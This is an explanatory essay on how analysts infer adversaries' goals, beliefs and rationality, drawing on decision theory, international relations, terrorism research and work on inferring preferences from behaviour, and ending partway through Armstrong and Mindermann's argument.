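# Misjudging What Adversaries Want: Rationality Seen from Inside and Outside

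## What goes into a prediction of what an adversary will do?

Governments, armies, police forces and companies routinely predict what a rival will do. Part of the work is counting resources such as tanks, money and days of fuel. It is harder to judge what the rival wants, what it believes and how it decides what to do, and a rival usually has good reason to keep all of this secret. An analyst who misjudges what a rival wants may conclude that it is irrational when it is choosing sensibly given its own goals. Research on such mistakes comes from decision theory (the formal study of choice under uncertainty), international relations, psychology and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Much of it starts from the same simple model of an actor, which consists of values, beliefs and a choice rule.

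The model is close to what people already do. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with an employee who wants a raise. The employee first has to work out what the boss cares about and how he makes decisions. If the employee misjudges the boss, the meeting will probably go badly.

### Values, beliefs and choice rules

Values enter the model as a utility function, which gives an outcome a higher number the more an actor wants it. The zero point and unit of these numbers are arbitrary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares them to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Only the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful. An analyst can therefore set the present state of affairs at 0 for convenience, but a utility of 40 for one government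 need not represent as strong a desire as a utility of 40 for another.

Beliefs enter a prediction as the actor's own probabilities, which may differ from the true odds. In *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis*, Bueno de Mesquita (2011) defines rational people as those who do what they believe, "perhaps mistakenly", is in their best interest. Other writers define rationality more strictly, but by his definition a leader who starts a hopeless war believing it can be won is still rational.

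The choice rule connects values and beliefs to an action. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. For each available act, the actor multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability it assigns to that outcome and adds up the results. It then picks the act with the highest total.

An example from Bueno de Mesquita's chapter shows how a change in beliefs alone can change what the rule predicts. A small armed group has carried out one attack and is deciding whether to approach the government for talks. It values a negotiated deal at 100, a second attention-getting attack at 40, and coming forward only to meet with silence or repression at 0. The group does not know whether the government is a compromiser or a suppressor, a hidden fact that game theorists call the government's type. If the group thinks the two equally likely, talks have an expected utility of 0.5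 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. That is more than 40, so it tries to negotiate. If the government then announces that it never negotiates with terrorists, and the group raises its probability of facing a suppressor to 0.7, the expected utility of talks falls to 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30, and the group attacks again. Its values and choice rule have not changed, but an analyst who saw only the second attack might well conclude that the group had become more extreme.

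Maximising expected utility is one choice rule among several, and an analyst often cannot tell which rule the other side follows. Banks and colleagues work through a sealed-bid auction in which Daphne and Apollo both want the same rare book. Daphne does not know what the book is worth to Apollo, how much money he has, or how likely he thinks a given bid is to win. She also does not know how he chooses his bid. He may be solving for a game-theoretic equilibrium (a pair of plans in which neither bidder would gain by changing only their own), or he may offer some fraction of the most he would pay. Banks and colleagues call uncertainty about his method concept uncertainty, and separate it from uncertainty about his values and beliefs. The distinction is useful because different combinations of values and methods can produce the same bid. A bid of 90 dollars could come from a man who would pay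 at most 100 and offers nine tenths of it, or from a man who would pay at most 180 and offers half.

### State R and the province

Suppose a government, State R, may seize a province from its neighbour. If R does nothing, the status quo continues, with a utility of 0. A successful attack is worth V to R. A failed one costs it L, so its utility is minus L. R puts the chance of success at p. The expected utility of attacking is then

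p × V − (1 − p) × L

and an R that maximises expected utility attacks if this comes to more than 0.

An observer, perhaps an intelligence service in the neighbouring state, assumes that V is 40, L is 60 and p is 0.3. R's expected payoff from attacking would then be 12 − 42 = −30. This is below the 0 that R gets by staying at home, so the observer predicts no attack, but R attacks.

Something in the observer's model was wrong, and any of the three parts could be at fault.

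| | V | L | p | Expected utility of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer assumed | 40 | 60 | 0.3 | 12 − 42 = −30 |
| R values the province more | 200 | 60 | 0.3 | 60 − 42 = +18 |
| R is more optimistic | 40 | 60 | 0.8 | 32 − 12 = +20 |
| R's choice rule failed | 40 | 60 | 0.3 | 12 − 42 = −30, and R attacked anyway |

Attacking beats the status quo when p, the chance of success, is greater than L / (V + L). With the observer's stakes this threshold is 60 / 100, or 0.6, well above R's supposed chance of 0.3. If the province is worth 200 to R, perhaps because its leaders regard it as the birthplace of the nation, the threshold drops to about 0.23, and a chance of 0.3 is enough. At that chance, any V above 140 would justify an attack. Decision theory does not treat a V of 200 as a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the standard account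 of rationality as a minimal one, which concerns whether an actor's attitudes fit together, not which desires are appropriate.

The observer could also have misread values other than V. R might fear failure less than the observer supposes. With V at 40 and p at 0.3, any L below about 17 makes the attack worthwhile. The observer could also be wrong to value inaction at zero. If R's rulers expect to lose power unless they act, doing nothing might be worth −50 to them, which would make an attack worth −30 the better option. Analysts easily miss this because they tend to ask what the rival would gain or lose by acting and forget to ask what it expects to happen if it does nothing.

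On the second explanation, the observer had R's values right, but R thought it would probably win. R may have known something about its own army that outsiders did not, or its generals may have been telling the leadership what it wanted to hear. R's calculation is the same either way. Such errors don't require irrationality. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that rational leaders can fail to reach a settlement better than war because they lack information and so miscalculate relative power or the other side's willingness to fight.

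The third explanation is that the observer's numbers were all correct and R attacked even though the attack was a bad bet given R's own goals and beliefs. Perhaps the leadership panicked, a frontier commander moved without orders, or nobody weighed how likely failure was and how bad it would be. Some of these failures are one-off mistakes, but others are habits, such as a ruler's tendency to consider only the best possible outcome. An observer could in principle learn about such a habit and use it in the next prediction.

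All three explanations account for the tanks crossing the border, so the attack alone does not show which is true. The difference matters because each would call for a different response.

### From a yes or no to a probability

The observer in the example also made the mistake of treating its guesses as facts, which led it to predict "no attack" without qualification. Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, study a decision structured almost exactly like State R's, with a status quo, a success, a failure, and a chance of success. They set the utility of failure at 0 and of success at 1, so the utility of the status quo equals the lowest chance of success at which the adversary would act. For the R that the observer imagined, this is the 0.6 found above.

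If the observer were certain of that 0.6, of R's 0.3, and of R's choice rule, the probability of an attack would be zero. But the observer has to estimate these from outside. Suppose its uncertainty about the gap between the two numbers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3, the estimated shortfall, and a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that R clears its own threshold is then about 16 per cent. An attack would still be unlikely, but it should not come as a complete shock.

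An observer can also quantify uncertainty about the choice rule. In some economic models, an actor usually takes the better option but sometimes does not, because of biases, rules of thumb or errors in carrying out a decision. One such model, the logit rule, makes the probability of each option proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. With the observer's estimates on the scale from 0 to 1, it gives an attack a probability of about 43 per cent. A rule that makes the probabilities proportional to the utilities gives 33 per cent. The forecast therefore ranges from zero to nearly even odds, depending on how reliably the observer thinks R picks its better option, even when R's supposed values and beliefs stay the same.

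Gomez and colleagues tested these ways of combining the parts on 96 people in a laboratory in April 2019. The adversaries were public figures, not wartime enemies. Participants predicted, for example, whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days, whether the head of Coca-Cola would announce a marijuana drink, and whether Rafael Nadal would enter a hard-court competition. They first gave a direct probability, then estimated the lowest chance of success at which the person would act and the person's actual chance of success. About 30 per cent of the direct forecasts contradicted the same participant's answers about the parts, which shows that people do not reliably combine the parts in their heads. For instance, some participants rated an act likely even though they had put its chance of success below the person's threshold.

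Combining the pieces by strict maximisation, with every forecast at 0 or 1 unless the two numbers tied, produced worse predictions than the participants' gut feeling. The softer rules did better than gut feeling. Three events are weak evidence about any particular formula, and some of the gain probably comes from caution. With utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, the logit rule can never give a probability below 27 or above 73 per cent, which limits how badly a poorly informed forecaster can score. Even so, around half of the combined forecasts scored worse than a constant answer of 50 per cent would have. The result is still a reason to avoid converting a negative expected utility straight into "they won't", as observers tend to do.

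### Deterrence, resolve and declared aims

Much of the writing on adversaries is about how to stop them, and its terms fit the same model. Deterrence means preventing an act by convincing the other side that the act's expected cost exceeds its expected benefit. Brookings' *What is deterrence, and what is its role in U.S. national defense* presents it as common sense that people tend to act when the benefits are higher than the costs. The difficulty is that the costs and benefits have to be weighed as the other side sees them. A threatened loss of 60 was more than enough to deter an adversary with the R in the observer's model.

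Resolve is how much an actor will bear for what is at stake. NSI's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), a summary of a talk by the Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer, describes it as the ability to stand firm while others back down, and stresses that nobody can observe it directly. In the State R example, one version of resolve is the largest L that R would risk. For the R that the observer imagined, this is about 17. An R that values the province at 200 would risk up to about 86. An R that is 80 per cent sure of winning would risk up to 160, even though it wants the province no more than the observer thought. So a state that looks fiercely determined from outside may have only an ordinary desire for the prize and an optimistic view of its chances.

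An actor's stated objective is the goal it declares, and its actual objective is the goal that guides its choices, declared or not. R might announce that it is protecting a minority in the province when its leaders are after the harbour. The two objectives can also coincide, and others may not believe a rival that says plainly what it wants. But outsiders have reason to be suspicious, because an actor in a dispute often gains by distorting the truth. Powell (2006) describes the problem as a combination of private information, for example about a side's payoffs or military strength, and incentives for each side to misrepresent what it knows. If R values the province at 40, it would like its neighbour to think the figure is 200, since a frightened neighbour may hand over territory without a fight. Bueno de Mesquita therefore gives little weight to private verbal threats, which take no effort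 to make, and more to actions such as mobilising an army, which would be expensive for a bluffer.

The phrase "actual objective" raises a philosophical question about what a utility function is. Some theorists think it measures something real in the actor, such as strength of desire. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, treat it as only a convenient way to represent the actor's preferences. Most people who study adversaries lean towards the first, realist view without saying so when they speak of a hidden goal that guides choices and that an observer might discover or miss.

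### Governments, armed groups and AI systems

The actors considered here are governments, armed groups, and AI systems that choose their own actions. A government is thousands of people with conflicting ambitions, so writing down one V for all of them is a simplification. The armed group in Bueno de Mesquita's example was split over whether to use violence, and its hardliners won the argument. He still gives it a single set of values because the government has to predict what the group will do once the argument is over. The simplification is safest when an established process turns disagreement into one decision, and worst when factions act on their own.

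The argument for using the model on AI systems is that none of its parts depends on the actor being human. If a system ranks outcomes, has some estimate of the state of the world, and uses both to choose actions, then values, beliefs and a choice rule describe it. Computer scientists have modelled agents this way for decades. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys programs that predict the behaviour of other agents, human or artificial, in poker, simulated robot football, negotiation and driving. Such programs try to infer, among other things, the other agent's goals, beliefs and way of making decisions.

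The same survey also shows how much an analyst has to assume before the model yields a prediction. The other agent may not do the same thing each time it meets the same situation, and it may learn and change while the observer is watching it. The observer also may not know which features of the situation the agent responds to, and Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can then be very unreliable. An analyst studying a foreign cabinet can fill some of these gaps from long experience with other people, but that experience is a much weaker guide to an AI system. Whether a given system has anything as stable as a utility function has to be tested by experiment.

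## By whose standard is an actor rational?

Suppose State R attacks its neighbour's province, loses, and ends up worse off than if it had not attacked. Commentators abroad will probably call its leaders irrational. Whether the commentators are right depends on what "irrational" means, and scholars use the word in several incompatible ways. Some consider only whether the attack suited R's own ends. Others look at R's evidence, at how its cabinet reached the decision, or at whether R's ends were acceptable. The same attack can pass some of these tests and fail others.

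### Fitting means to ends

David Hume took a very narrow view of reason in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), arguing that it can show people what is true and how to get what they want, but cannot tell them what to want. In his view, even someone who would rather see the world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger was not reasoning badly. Modern writers use the term instrumental rationality for choosing suitable means to one's own ends, given one's own beliefs. An R that invades because it badly wants the province and believes an invasion will win it is rational in this sense, however odd outsiders find the desire.

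John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added a test of consistency in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They showed that an actor whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. One condition is transitivity. If R prefers the province to a harbour, and the harbour to a mine, it must also prefer the province to the mine. If it preferred the mine to the province instead, a mediator could charge R a small fee for each swap and bring it back to the option it started with. Another condition is independence. If R prefers the province to the harbour, it must also prefer a 30 per cent chance of the province to a 30 per cent chance of the harbour, as long as the remaining 70 per cent is the same in both gambles.

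Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived both the probabilities and the utilities from the actor's preferences. His account requires an actor's probabilities to be consistent with one another, but not to match anyone else's, so an R that puts its chance of victory at 0.8 is not irrational merely because foreign experts put it at 0.3.

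A single attack easily satisfies these conditions, because it usually takes at least two choices to reveal an inconsistency. An outsider who sees only the invasion can almost never show that R broke them. R would break them with a single attack if its choice rule failed and it attacked against its own preferences, but the outsider would need to know R's private estimates to detect this.

### Good reasons and good procedures

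Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organisations, separated the quality of a choice from the quality of the thinking behind it. Behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the actor's goals under the conditions the actor faces. It is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, given limited time, information and ability to calculate. Suppose R's true chance of success is 0.3. Its cabinet spends months on an honest study, estimates the chance at 0.8 because of a flaw nobody could have spotted, and attacks for a prize worth 40. That decision is procedurally rational but substantively irrational. If the president instead decides by coin toss to attack for a prize worth 200, the decision is substantively rational but procedurally irrational.

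For Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, the test is whether an argument can change anyone's mind. A choice is objectively rational if the chooser can convince others that it is right. It is subjectively rational if others cannot convince the chooser that it is wrong. Their mathematical version covers cases in which the evidence is too thin to support one probability and leaves a whole set of them, C. With u as the chooser's own utility function, an act f is at least as good as an act g

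- objectively, if the expected utility of f is at least that of g for every probability in C;
- subjectively, if the lowest expected utility of f across C is at least the lowest expected utility of g.

Suppose the evidence about R's army is compatible with any chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8. If R values the province at 40 and would lose 60 in a defeat, the expected utility of attacking ranges from −30 to +20, while staying at home yields 0. Nobody can prove that R should attack or that it should not, so neither choice is objectively rational. If R values the province at 200 instead, the range is +18 to +148. Attacking is then better at every chance the evidence allows, and R could defend the decision to anyone who accepted how much it wanted the province.

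R must choose even when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the worst-case rule, R compares −30 with 0 and does not attack. This rule depends on an axiom the economists call Caution, which favours an act with a certain result unless there is a compelling case for the uncertain one. They acknowledge that this is a demanding assumption and discuss ways to relax it. Without Caution, R could settle on a chance of 0.7, expect a gain of 10 and attack, and no critic could prove R wrong. A hawk and a dove in the same cabinet, with the same goals and intelligence reports, could both be subjectively rational.

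Gilboa and colleagues note that "intersubjective" would be more precise than "objective", because their definition relies on persuading people, not on an external truth. They also allow that the arguments people find convincing may vary with culture or personality. This matters a good deal between rival states, because R's general staff might accept a case for war that no foreign ministry abroad would find persuasive.

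### Rational but not reasonable

Some writers on deterrence distinguish a rational opponent from a reasonable one. A rational opponent chooses means that suit its goals, and a reasonable one also has goals, perceptions and norms that the observer finds familiar. American planners in the Cold War often assumed Soviet leaders were both, and so expected them to weigh threats roughly as a Western government would. An opponent that risks ruin for its nation's birthplace may be rational but seem unreasonable to a neighbour who sees only a poor farming district.

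*Strategic Rationality Is Not Enough* (Jablonsky 1991), a US Army War College study of Nazi Germany, gives a less extreme example. In 1973 the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat was willing to risk military defeat to improve his political position. According to Jablonsky, most Israelis saw no substitute for victory, so they did not expect an offensive that could not achieve it. The offensive suited Sadat's political goal, which the Israelis had not considered.

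Jablonsky also recounts a dispute over whether an end can itself be irrational. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan thought it could. He wrote that a paranoid man who waits until dark to attack his imagined persecutors may be a master strategist but is no model of rationality, and that Satan is a fool and not just a clever being with a bad heart. Felix Oppenheim, a political theorist, replied that "rational" properly describes beliefs and choices of means, so Satan could be entirely rational, which is why he would be so dangerous. Jablonsky keeps the narrow definition and makes the moral judgement separately, so that a state can pursue "crazy" goals rationally. This is more useful for prediction, because condemning R's goal does not help its neighbour work out where R will send its tanks, and it may tempt the neighbour to assume that R will also be incompetent.

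### How states think

The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato offered a more demanding standard in *How States Think* (2023). Most major theories of international relations assume that states act rationally, and Mearsheimer and Rosato wanted to show that most states do, most of the time. According to *Evil?*, The Misesian's review of the book, they also worried that people who think a hostile dictator cannot respond to incentives tend to conclude that only overwhelming force will work.

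Their definition covers both goals and strategy. According to Gluck's critical review, *What Makes a State Rational?* (2023), they count a state as "goal rational" if its primary aim is to survive, even if it also has other aims, including cruel ones. In a public conversation with Lieven, Mearsheimer explained that survival comes first because a state that does not survive cannot pursue anything else (Lieven and Mearsheimer, *John Mearsheimer*, 2024).

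Strategic rationality requires policymakers to act on a credible theory and the state to combine their views through deliberation. A theory is a simplified account of how some part of the world works, such as the claim that democracies do not fight one another. It is credible if its assumptions are realistic, its logic is consistent and the evidence supports it. Mearsheimer and Rosato find credible theories in three schools: realism, which stresses the competition for power; liberalism, which stresses trade, institutions and democracy; and constructivism, which stresses ideas. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* lists some of the thinking they reject, including racial theories, reliance on historical analogies, and the domino theory, the idea that a change of regime in one country spreads to its neighbours.

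Deliberation means vigorous and uninhibited debate. Policymakers may agree from the outset, reach agreement through debate, or fail to agree and leave the choice to whoever has the final say. Silencing people, lying to them or withholding information from them makes the process irrational.

By Mearsheimer's standard, a decision's results do not affect whether it was rational. He told Lieven that he had expected NATO expansion to cause a lot of trouble, and he believes it did. He still calls the decision to expand rational because it drew on three liberal theories that scholars take seriously.

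Suppose R's ministers believe that the neighbour is rearming and that the balance of power will soon turn against them. They debate this freely, and the president chooses war. By this definition the attack is rational, but it would be irrational if the defence minister had hidden a forecast of defeat from the others. Whether the attack succeeds makes no difference in either case. If R knowingly valued recovering the nation's birthplace above its own survival, it would fail the test of goals, though Hume would not have called that preference irrational.

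Mearsheimer and Rosato applied the definition to ten decisions that other writers had often called irrational, and found all ten rational. They accepted that four others were irrational. Another review, Insight Turkey's *How States Think*, names all of these except Germany's naval policy.

| | Grand strategy | Crisis decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Germany towards the Triple Entente before 1914; Japan towards the Soviet Union before the Second World War; France towards Nazi Germany; US "liberal hegemony" after the Cold War; NATO expansion | Germany starting the First World War; Japan attacking Pearl Harbor; Germany invading the Soviet Union; the US settling the Cuban Missile Crisis; the Soviet Union invading Czechoslovakia |
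| Irrational | Germany's naval policy before the First World War; Britain's avoidance of a continental army commitment before the Second | The US-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961; the US invasion of Iraq in 2003 |

If the ten verdicts are right, they seriously undermine the use of Pearl Harbor or July 1914 as a standard example of madness. They are weaker support for the claim that most states are rational most of the time, because the ten decisions were chosen for their bad reputation and can't be used to estimate how often states act rationally.

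### Was there really a debate?

Gluck doubts the verdicts themselves, because the case studies are short. Mearsheimer and Rosato say that after the Munich crisis of 1938, French policymakers deliberated and reached a consensus to deter Germany and seek a Soviet alliance. Gluck finds no account of how this happened, and nothing to rule out that Prime Minister Édouard Daladier and a few senior officials strong-armed the rest. He adds that a policy's fit with realist theory does not prove that its makers were thinking as realists. He makes the same complaint about their remarks on American escalation in Vietnam, which is not one of the ten cases. Advisers met President Johnson, but that does not show that anyone took their views into account.

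Gluck goes too far in concluding that the claim of routine rationality is "not falsifiable", because Mearsheimer and Rosato describe conduct that would count against a state's rationality and say they found it in four cases. His evidence supports a more modest complaint, that they did not examine the other ten cases closely enough to find such conduct if it was there.

In *Thinking Like a State* (2023), an exchange in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, Mearsheimer and Rosato responded to similar criticisms from the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo. They said they had studied a large secondary literature that reflects the documentary record, and that she had neither challenged their reading of the ten cases nor named any evidence they had missed. This is a fair reply to a general charge of neglecting the archives, but it does not address Gluck's specific doubts about France.

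Yarhi-Milo's own objection is harder to answer. She argues that the definition cannot distinguish real deliberation from staged deliberation, because most cases fall between open debate and obvious suppression. Authoritarian leaders often hold discussions after they have already decided. Mearsheimer and Rosato call Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine rational and the American invasion of Iraq irrational. Yet she points out that officials in Washington did argue, including over how many troops Iraq would need, while Russia's Security Council endorsed Putin's policy on television without dissent. Mearsheimer and Rosato reply that Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld shut down discussion of what would follow the fall of Baghdad. They may well be right, but the verdict then depends on how much suppression makes a decision irrational, and the definition sets no threshold.

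The historian Geoffrey Roberts (2023) raises a different difficulty in his review of the book. He notes that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev consulted his colleagues at length before invading Czechoslovakia, whereas Stalin, at the height of his power, took briefings and then deliberated mostly alone. Roberts asks whether that really made Stalin's foreign policy less rational. Classing Stalin as irrational because he did not deliberate with colleagues would have done little to help a rival predict him.

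Gluck's remaining objection is that acting on a credible theory hardly differs from maximising expected utility. Mearsheimer and Rosato say leaders cannot calculate probabilities because international politics is too uncertain. Gluck answers that some outcomes are clearly more likely than others. The United States, for example, would do better to guard against terrorist attacks than against a British landing in Massachusetts. Anyone who uses a theory and evidence to decide what will probably happen is doing something close to estimating probabilities.

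He is right about that, but the two standards still differ over where beliefs may come from. If R's president believes he has a 0.8 chance of victory because an astrologer told him so, the president can still maximise expected utility correctly. He would then meet Savage's conditions but fail the requirement of a credible theory.

### Is their test an outside standard?

An outside standard judges an actor by the observer's goals, beliefs or norms instead of the actor's own. Mearsheimer and Rosato try to avoid using one. They do not ask whether a policy was wise or decent, and they accept that liberal policies can be rational even when they, as realists, think them mistaken. But outside judgements enter their test in at least three places.

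One standard of rationality requires an actor to put survival first. This is a safe assumption about most governments and hardly imposes an outside goal on them, since they need to survive to get almost anything else they want. It fails for rulers who would rather see the state destroyed than surrender something sacred, and it is unclear how it applies to a ruler who cares more about keeping office than about keeping the country independent. Lieven made a related objection to Mearsheimer, that a threat to American global hegemony is not a threat to the survival of the United States. Mearsheimer replied that the rationality of seeking hegemony depends on whether a plausible theory supports it.

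The observer also decides whether a theory is credible. Insight Turkey objects that Mearsheimer and Rosato assume policymakers inside and outside the West know theories produced by Western scholars. A government may instead act on ideas of honour, religious duty or historical destiny that are not among those theories. The demand for uninhibited debate is a third standard set from outside, and many governments have never claimed to follow it.

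The test still has some use. A state that checks its assumptions when it hears bad news will probably make fewer avoidable mistakes, so it helps an analyst to know whether a rival does this. But a rival can fail the test and still be easy to predict. If R's leaders sincerely believe a discredited domino theory, an observer who knows this can work out what they will do next.

### What do terrorists want?

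So far, the example has stipulated R's goals. Real analysts often begin with what an actor says it wants, and research on terrorism shows how much can depend on that starting point. According to what scholars call the strategic model, terrorist groups attack civilians because they expect this to advance their political aims better than the alternatives would. Abrahms (2008) argued in *What Terrorists Really Want* that the model fits the evidence poorly and assigns terrorists the wrong goals. In his view, terrorists are rational but use terrorism mainly to form close emotional ties with fellow members.

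Before giving his evidence, Abrahms explained what would count against the model. West Germany's Red Army Faction, for example, called itself Marxist. That stated objective would be in doubt if the group kept changing its demands, fought mainly against other groups with the same programme, or carried on after its grievances had been resolved.

He then described seven tendencies across dozens of groups since the late 1960s:

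- Groups do not achieve their stated political goals by attacking civilians.
- They do not use terrorism as a last resort, and seldom turn into peaceful parties.
- They reject compromises that offer significant concessions.
- Their political demands keep changing.
- They generally attack anonymously.
- Groups with identical programmes often attack each other more than their shared enemy.
- They resist disbanding after consistent failure, or after their grievances have been resolved.

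In the 28 well-known campaigns that Abrahms studied in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), no group achieved its stated policy goals by attacking civilians. Governments can hardly make concessions to attackers they cannot identify, yet Abrahms reports that unknown perpetrators carried out 64 per cent of terrorist attacks worldwide after 1968, and that three in four attacks went unclaimed after September 2001.

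Some of the seven tendencies are better evidence about goals than others. Failure in all 28 campaigns is striking, but it could come from false beliefs. A group might sincerely want the British out of Northern Ireland and wrongly think that bombs will get them out, just as an over-optimistic R attacks for a province it values only moderately. Anonymity could also be explained by, for example, fear of retaliation. Abrahms cites studies that find more terrorist organisations in countries with more freedom of expression and association, which suggests that peaceful routes were open to these groups. But organising is also easier in free countries, so the correlation does not show that groups turned down promising alternatives. The refusal to disband once a grievance has been resolved is much stronger evidence, because over-optimism cannot explain why a group keeps fighting for something it already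 has.

In *What Makes Terrorists Tick* (2009), a published correspondence, Erica Chenoweth and other critics welcomed Abrahms's challenge to rational-choice accounts but thought he had gone too far on too little evidence. They argued that a strategic explanation can cover the puzzling behaviour once it takes a group's internal dynamics into account. For example, a leader might reject a good compromise because accepting it would hand the movement to a rival. That decision would be strategic, but it would serve a goal other than the group's published programme.

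Other scholars defend the political explanation more directly. A contributor to the book *Cutting the Fuse*, writing in the Washington Examiner, said the book's case studies of the eight largest suicide terrorist campaigns show groups using such attacks strategically, to force foreign troops out of territory the groups regard as their homeland. Abrahms had already objected that the successes such scholars cite are guerrilla campaigns against military and diplomatic targets, not attacks on civilians, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as terrorism. Abrahms was still arguing against the strategic model in *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (2015).

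The two sides may also be describing different people. A recruit can join for comradeship while the leader who sends him out has a political plan. The answer to "What do terrorists want?" may therefore depend on whether one is predicting who will join or whether the leadership will accept a ceasefire.

### Choosing the goal afterwards

Abrahms and his critics both explain puzzling behaviour by proposing a goal other than the stated one. This is often the right approach, but an observer can always find another goal that fits. If R invades and loses, perhaps it wanted to distract its public from a bad harvest. If the public then riots, perhaps R wanted an excuse for martial law. An observer could even assign a utility of 1 to whatever R did and 0 to everything else. Any act would then be optimal, so calling R rational would tell us nothing about R.

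Kahler (1998), in *Rationality in International Relations*, describes a related dispute. "Thin" accounts of rationality assume only that actors choose suitable means to their ends, and some critics consider them empty. "Thick" accounts add specific assumptions about what actors want and believe. These assumptions make the accounts easier to refute, but an analyst who wants predictions needs to take that risk.

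Kahler's discussion of Woodrow Wilson shows how hard it can be to decide which goals to judge an actor by. Alexander and Juliette George argued that inner conflicts drove the president to self-defeating behaviour that helped to defeat the Treaty of Versailles in the United States. Kahler notes that they would have to show that Wilson's behaviour was nonrational by his own goals, whether his short-term political ends or the longer-term goals he had set himself. The demand is fair, but a defender of Wilson's rationality can always suggest another long-term goal. Settling the argument requires evidence of Wilson's goals apart from the behaviour in dispute.

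Private minutes, orders and budgets written before the act are usually better evidence than speeches, though officials also write minutes with future readers in mind. Spending can also be evidence, since an R that wants the province for its harbour should be training port engineers and ordering ships. For an armed group, analysts can ask whether recruits joined through friends or because of the political programme, and what the group did when it got what it had demanded.

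Offers that would satisfy one possible goal but not another are especially informative. If R says it is protecting a minority, the neighbour can offer international guarantees for that minority while keeping the harbour. Acceptance would support R's stated objective, while refusal would count against it only if R had good reason to trust the guarantees.

The observer also has to say in advance what would prove the proposed goal wrong, and must not infer the goal from an act and then use the same act to confirm it. It is circular to infer from the invasion that R values the province at 200 and then explain the invasion by that value. Even a long series of choices can fit more than one goal. But an observer can check some consequences of the 200 estimate. Suppose R is preparing a second attack, and the neighbour shows it convincing proof that its chance of success is only 0.3. R should now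 stay at home if it valued the province at 40 and had merely been over-optimistic, but should attack anyway if it values the province at 200.

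## Can an outsider work out an actor's goals from its behaviour?

Observers can seldom make sure of what a rival believes by showing it convincing proof. They usually see only its choices and must infer its goals from them.

### Revealed preference

The economist Paul Samuelson developed the idea of revealed preference, which means inferring what an actor wants from what it chooses. A shopper who buys apples when pears cost the same reveals a preference for apples, and an economist can infer this without a theory of what goes on in the shopper's head.

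Inferring preferences from choices works fairly well when shoppers buy fruit, because they know what they will get. It works less well when the result of a choice is uncertain. Suppose a poacher prefers the animals on the ridge but always sets his snares by the river. A night's catch is worth 100 to him on the ridge and 60 by the river, but nothing if rangers find the snares. He puts the chance of that at 0.5 on the ridge and 0.1 by the river, so the ridge has an expected utility of 50 and the river 54. A ranger who saw only where he set his snares might wrongly conclude that he prefers the river's animals. To infer the poacher's values from his choice, the ranger has to know or assume what he believes about the patrols.

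Hausman (2000) argues in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* that economists should abandon revealed preference. In his view, its defenders reasonably wanted economics to be testable, but wrongly concluded that economists must not refer to mental states they cannot observe. He thinks game theory shows the mistake especially clearly. The outcome of a game depends on every player's strategy, so an observer can infer little about which outcome a player prefers from that player's choice without knowing what the player expected the others to do. Some preferences never show up in behaviour. If a threat works, nobody carries it out, so an observer does not find out how much the threatener would have minded doing so.

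Economists can still use choices to test theories about games, but they must first assume what the players know. In *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, Ray and Zhou (2000) showed when observed outcomes are consistent with players who each follow the best plan from every point in the game onwards. Their conditions apply to games with complete information, in which the players know each other's payoffs, but rival governments seldom have that knowledge.

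### Many goals fit the same behaviour

The poacher example rests on the assumption that he chooses sensibly given his beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They considered a machine meant to infer what a person wants by watching them. They gave it the person's environment and entire policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, which is far better data than any spy has.

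The observer has to split the policy, π, into two parts. One is a reward function R, which gives a number to each act in each situation and serves as a utility function. The other is a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes the actor's beliefs and choice rule, with every bias and blind spot. A planner and reward function fit the behaviour if p(R) = π.

Any reward function can fit any policy, because some planner will always lead from one to the other. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the policy regardless. The poacher's behaviour therefore fits the goal of saving the animals, if he pursues that goal perversely enough. The table shows four of the planner-reward pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, applied to the poacher.

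| Goal | Planner | What the pair implies about the poacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Produces his actual behaviour whatever the goal is | He wants nothing and sets snares by rote |
| 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Takes the act with the highest immediate reward | He is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does |
| −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | He hates everything he does and is perfectly anti-rational |
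| His true goal with every number's sign reversed | His true planner, working to minimise where it used to maximise | He wants to go home empty-handed and is bad at it |

These explanations look silly, and we would usually rule them out with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the pair. They argue that the razor fails.

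1. A program that writes out a fitting pair needs only a short addition to write out the policy, since it just has to apply the planner to the goal. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A program that writes out the policy needs only a short addition to write out any of the first three pairs in the table. For the second pair, the addition is "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else".
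3. Those three pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
4. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a short addition, so the true pair and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

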